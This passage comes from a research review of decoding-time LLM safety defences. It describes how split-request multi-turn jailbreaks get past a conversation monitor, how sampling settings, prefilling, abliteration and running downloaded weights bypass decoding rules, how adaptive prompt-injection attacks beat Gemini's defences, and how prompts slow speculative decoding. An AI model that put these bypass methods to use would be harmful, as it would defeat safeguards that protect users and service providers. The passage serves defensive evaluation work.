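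Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 four-turn conversations, of which 2,526 (42.1%) ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those (12.1%). It raised alarms slightly more often, 15.1% of the time, in conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. Even if every correct alarm had stopped the conversation in time, 37% of the conversations would still have ended in a jailbreak.

Refusing single-prompt attacks did not predict how well a model resisted split requests. Four of the six models, with no defence, refused all 100 single-prompt attacks. When the attacker split the request, success rates against those four ranged from 5.0% for OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

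The audit has no multi-turn results without the monitor, so the 42.1% doesn't show how much the monitor helped. The figures also combine turns scored by keywords with turns scored by a language model, and the two methods may perform quite differently. The monitor's designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues attribute the difference to that benchmark's questions, which looked more suspicious individually. The attacker in the audit did not adapt to the monitor, so a determined one might do better.

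A decoding rule that judges each reply separately has the same difficulty. Suppose someone assembles the burglary plan by asking three separate questions about locks, tools and empty houses. Each answer is harmless on its own, so even an exact value function would allow all three. SEAT's smoothed risk has a similar gap, because it adds up evidence over the tokens of one reply and not over the conversation. A distance limit on each reply lets the allowances add up across replies, as in Cohen's construction that leaks a dataset a few bits at a time.

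A guard that judged the whole conversation might block the third answer, but the user would already have the other two and could ask the third question in a new conversation. Agent-C avoids much of this problem because its rules on tool calls don't depend on guessing the purpose of a series of polite questions.

### Settings and formats

Many services let users choose a temperature or limit sampling to the most likely tokens. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) examined a model hardened by latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to stay safe even when its hidden states are disturbed. A search for jailbreaks found none under the default decoding method, but found them for 2.34% of prompts when sampling was allowed from the five most likely tokens at each step. That is still a strong result. For other models, the paper found prompts that looked safe only because the evaluation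 had used one particular setting.

A user's sampling settings can also affect how well a decoding rule works, and the effect can depend on whether the service applies them before or after the rule. Suppose a rule has lowered the probability of "Sure" to 1% and raised "Sorry" to 99%. If the service then applies a user's temperature of 2, "Sure" rises to about 9%. If the rule had removed "Sure" altogether, it would stay at zero at any temperature. A developer who reweights tokens should therefore apply the user's settings first or prevent users from changing them. SafeDecoding's main tests used greedy decoding, so they don't show how well it works when the user controls sampling.

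Anthropic's text watermark, a hidden statistical mark in Claude's output, is an example. According to Anthropic, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the mark if the request changes the temperature or similar settings, which suggests that the mark depends on how the service chooses tokens. Several newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, reject requests with non-default sampling settings, so users cannot change them.

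An attacker who sets the output format can prevent the model from refusing in words, and can revise the format after each response. When Zhang and colleagues allowed up to ten revisions, the attacker gained little against models trained with CodeShield. A grammar that excluded the varied safe programs these models write would also have excluded much of the code needed for a harmful program. But CodeShield changes the model's parameters, so this result is evidence for a training method, not a decoding rule.

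A service can also always let the model answer in ordinary text. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error if a developer tries to force a tool call. The developer can still require any call to have a valid form, but the model may answer in text instead. The release notes give no reason for the change, so it may have nothing to do with safety.

### Why the rule disappears with the weights

A decoding rule is part of the program that chooses tokens, not the model weights. Someone who downloads the weights can load them into any standard program, without SafeDecoding or a value filter, and get the next-token distribution as training left it. Publishing the rule alongside the model doesn't prevent this, because nobody can make the user switch it on.

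Users who run a model themselves can also disable separate filters on its input and output. Developers of downloadable models therefore have to build their protection into the weights, which attackers can also modify. *INSEP* (2026) uses training to make abliteration harder. Abliteration is an edit to the weights that removes a model's tendency to refuse.

*INSEP* also covers prefilling, an attack that requires no change to the weights. During training, each harmful request is paired with one of 86 compliant openings, resampled at every step, and the model learns to refuse after any of them. The evaluation uses different openings, so a model that had only memorised the 86 would fail. This method resembles the deeper alignment training of Qi and colleagues, and its effect remains when someone copies the weights.

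Whether an attacker can remove a decoding rule depends on who runs the decoder, not on whether the weights are public. A company that hosts a downloadable model can apply any of the decoding rules, and its customers can't remove them. Most experiments on decoding-time defences used models such as Vicuna and Llama. Their results are relevant to this kind of service, but have little bearing on what someone can do with a private copy of the same model. Anyone running a private copy can leave the rules out, and so can someone who steals a closed model's weights.

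### Why old attacks overstate robustness

A fixed list of attacks contains those found before the defence existed. An attacker can use any of them or look for new ones, so the best result from the list is a lower limit on what the attacker can achieve. The attacker may do only slightly better than this if the defence addresses the cause of the problem, or much better if it detects features that the listed attacks happen to share.

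Perplexity filters are an example of the second case. They flag prompts that a language model finds improbable, and they work well on GCG, whose suffixes look like random tokens. Pratap and colleagues tested such a filter on jailbreaks written in fluent language, using five different thresholds, and it flagged no prompts in 3,000 checks. Another defence, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. On Microsoft's Phi-4, it raised attack success from 24% to 38%, perhaps because the noise disrupted the wording that the model had learned to refuse.

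In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured the effect of adaptation on the company's own models. They studied attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for another person. For example, a malicious email might tell the agent to send the user's passport number to a stranger. The attacker controls only the email, not the user's prompt or the model.

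Researchers tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0. Four changed the prompt, for instance by adding a warning, and four tried to detect the attack. The researchers used three automated methods to search for attacks, first on the undefended model and then with each defence in place. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method, the adaptive attack, found with the defence in place, did at least as well as the one found without it.

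It did worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search a poor signal without making the model robust, so old attacks could still get through. A careful evaluation therefore needs both kinds of attack.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of these attacks. Shi and colleagues first reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks built for Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. They then searched for new attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself. In a task where the agent reads a calendar entry, the three methods had success rates of 94.6%, 59.6% and 0%, so an evaluator who had used only the third would have reported a perfect defence.

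Comparing 18% with 94.6% somewhat exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the 18% covers five tools and three kinds of private data, while the 94.6% is for the strongest attack on one task. Training did help in other tests, reducing the same method's success on an email task from 99.8% to 53.6%. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%, but a warning not to reveal private information can also stop the agent from sharing it when the user wants it to.

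*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind Anchored Decoding, tested seven existing defences on smaller models. The defences used prompts, filters, hidden signals or training. For each defence, the study took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

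Some of the defences that performed best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The attackers kept the same goal but reworded the hidden instruction until it no longer resembled what the defence had learned to recognise. Part of the measured rise may come from the choice of test cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones, which take far more computation, ran on 40 that the researchers selected as vulnerable.

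Neither study tested a decoding-time defence, and no published work appears to have let an attacker optimise against SafeDecoding, SSD, SecDecoding, a value filter or any of the rollback methods. Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on six published attacks, many of which later papers reuse, and *TrajGuard* names GCG and PAIR as typical of the jailbreaks that methods like SafeDecoding aim to stop. The attacks used in these tests include fluent ones such as DeepInception, so they are more varied than those in the perplexity filter's original tests.

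The size of the effect could well differ for decoding rules, because an attacker has to get past an input filter only once but must defeat a continuously active rule at many tokens. But most of these rules depend on a signal that a prompt can influence, such as the probability of a disclaimer, the path of the hidden states or a small model's preference for refusal. An attacker who knows the signal can search for prompts that keep it from triggering the defence. Until someone runs that search, the published success rates are best read as results for attackers who don't know about the defence.

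Exact rules on form are the main exception, because no prompt can change what a grammar allows. To guard against instructions hidden in emails, a similar rule could forbid the agent to send private data to any address outside an approved list. The rule would check the tool call itself, regardless of the wording that led to it, but an attacker might still misuse calls that the rule permits.

### Attacks on speed

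An attacker may want to make a service slow or expensive instead of getting harmful text from it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (July 2026) that a short addition to a prompt can do this to a service that uses speculative decoding, the draft-and-check technique that SSD builds on.

The speed of the technique depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's draft. If the small model gives a token probability q(v) and the large model gives it p(v), the chance of acceptance is

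min(1, p(v) / q(v))

If the small model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the large model gives it 0.3, the token passes one time in three. A prompt that makes the small model give high probability to wrong tokens therefore wastes much of that model's drafting, even if the final answer looks normal.

On school mathematics problems, the attack raised the average time per answer by 62.3%, from 26.1 to 42.3 seconds. The number of accepted tokens per round fell from 6.0 to 3.7, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. The same addition slowed news summaries by 30.4% and programming tasks by 141.8%. The attack would be easier to notice on programming tasks because the share of correct programs fell from 82.9% to 68.3%.

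The attacker needs copies of both models to prepare the attack, but not to use it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that one slow request could also delay other users, because a busy server processes many requests together.

SSD treats low agreement between the two models as a warning sign, so a prompt that made them disagree about a harmless question might both slow the reply and cause a needless refusal. Nobody has tested this. Keeping the small model private would make such a prompt harder to find, but the model is built from TinyLlama, which anyone can download.

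Other safety rules could be abused in a similar way. A prompt that keeps triggering CARE's guard makes the system write the same 40-token passage up to six times. With consensus sampling, a prompt that reduces the overlap between the models uses more rounds and may end with no answer. A limit on attempts caps the wasted computation, but a system that reaches the limit must either refuse the user or release text that has not passed its check.

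### What providers say they use

Of all decoding rules, grammar constraints have the clearest evidence of commercial use. Anthropic introduced structured outputs as a test feature in November 2025 and made them a regular part of its service in January 2026. The feature guarantees that a reply follows the developer's chosen format, and a related option checks the inputs to tools. Both are mainly meant to make the output reliable for other programs, and neither checks whether the content is harmful.

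A billing notice from September 2026 distinguishes refusals that arrive before any output from those that arrive "mid-stream", which suggests that the system also stops some replies after they have begun. The notice doesn't explain what detects the problem, or whether the system ever goes back and rewrites the text as CARE does.

Anthropic has also restricted prefilling. Its earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling to skip introductory text, produce output in a set format and keep the model in character. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, no longer accepts prefilled replies, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can reject them too. Anthropic gave no reason in the Opus 4.6 announcement. Structured outputs, which cover one of the main legitimate uses of prefilling, had become generally available a week earlier, so the motive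 may not have been safety. The change still removes a form of control that SafeDecoding could not defend against.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6, but is slightly more susceptible to prefilling and harmful system prompts.

No major provider appears to have said publicly that it uses a distance limit, a safety-tuned mixture or a value filter to prevent harmful replies. Some may use one without announcing it, since a published description would help attackers adapt. The public evidence for these methods therefore comes from laboratory tests, mostly with small downloadable models, rather than from live services.
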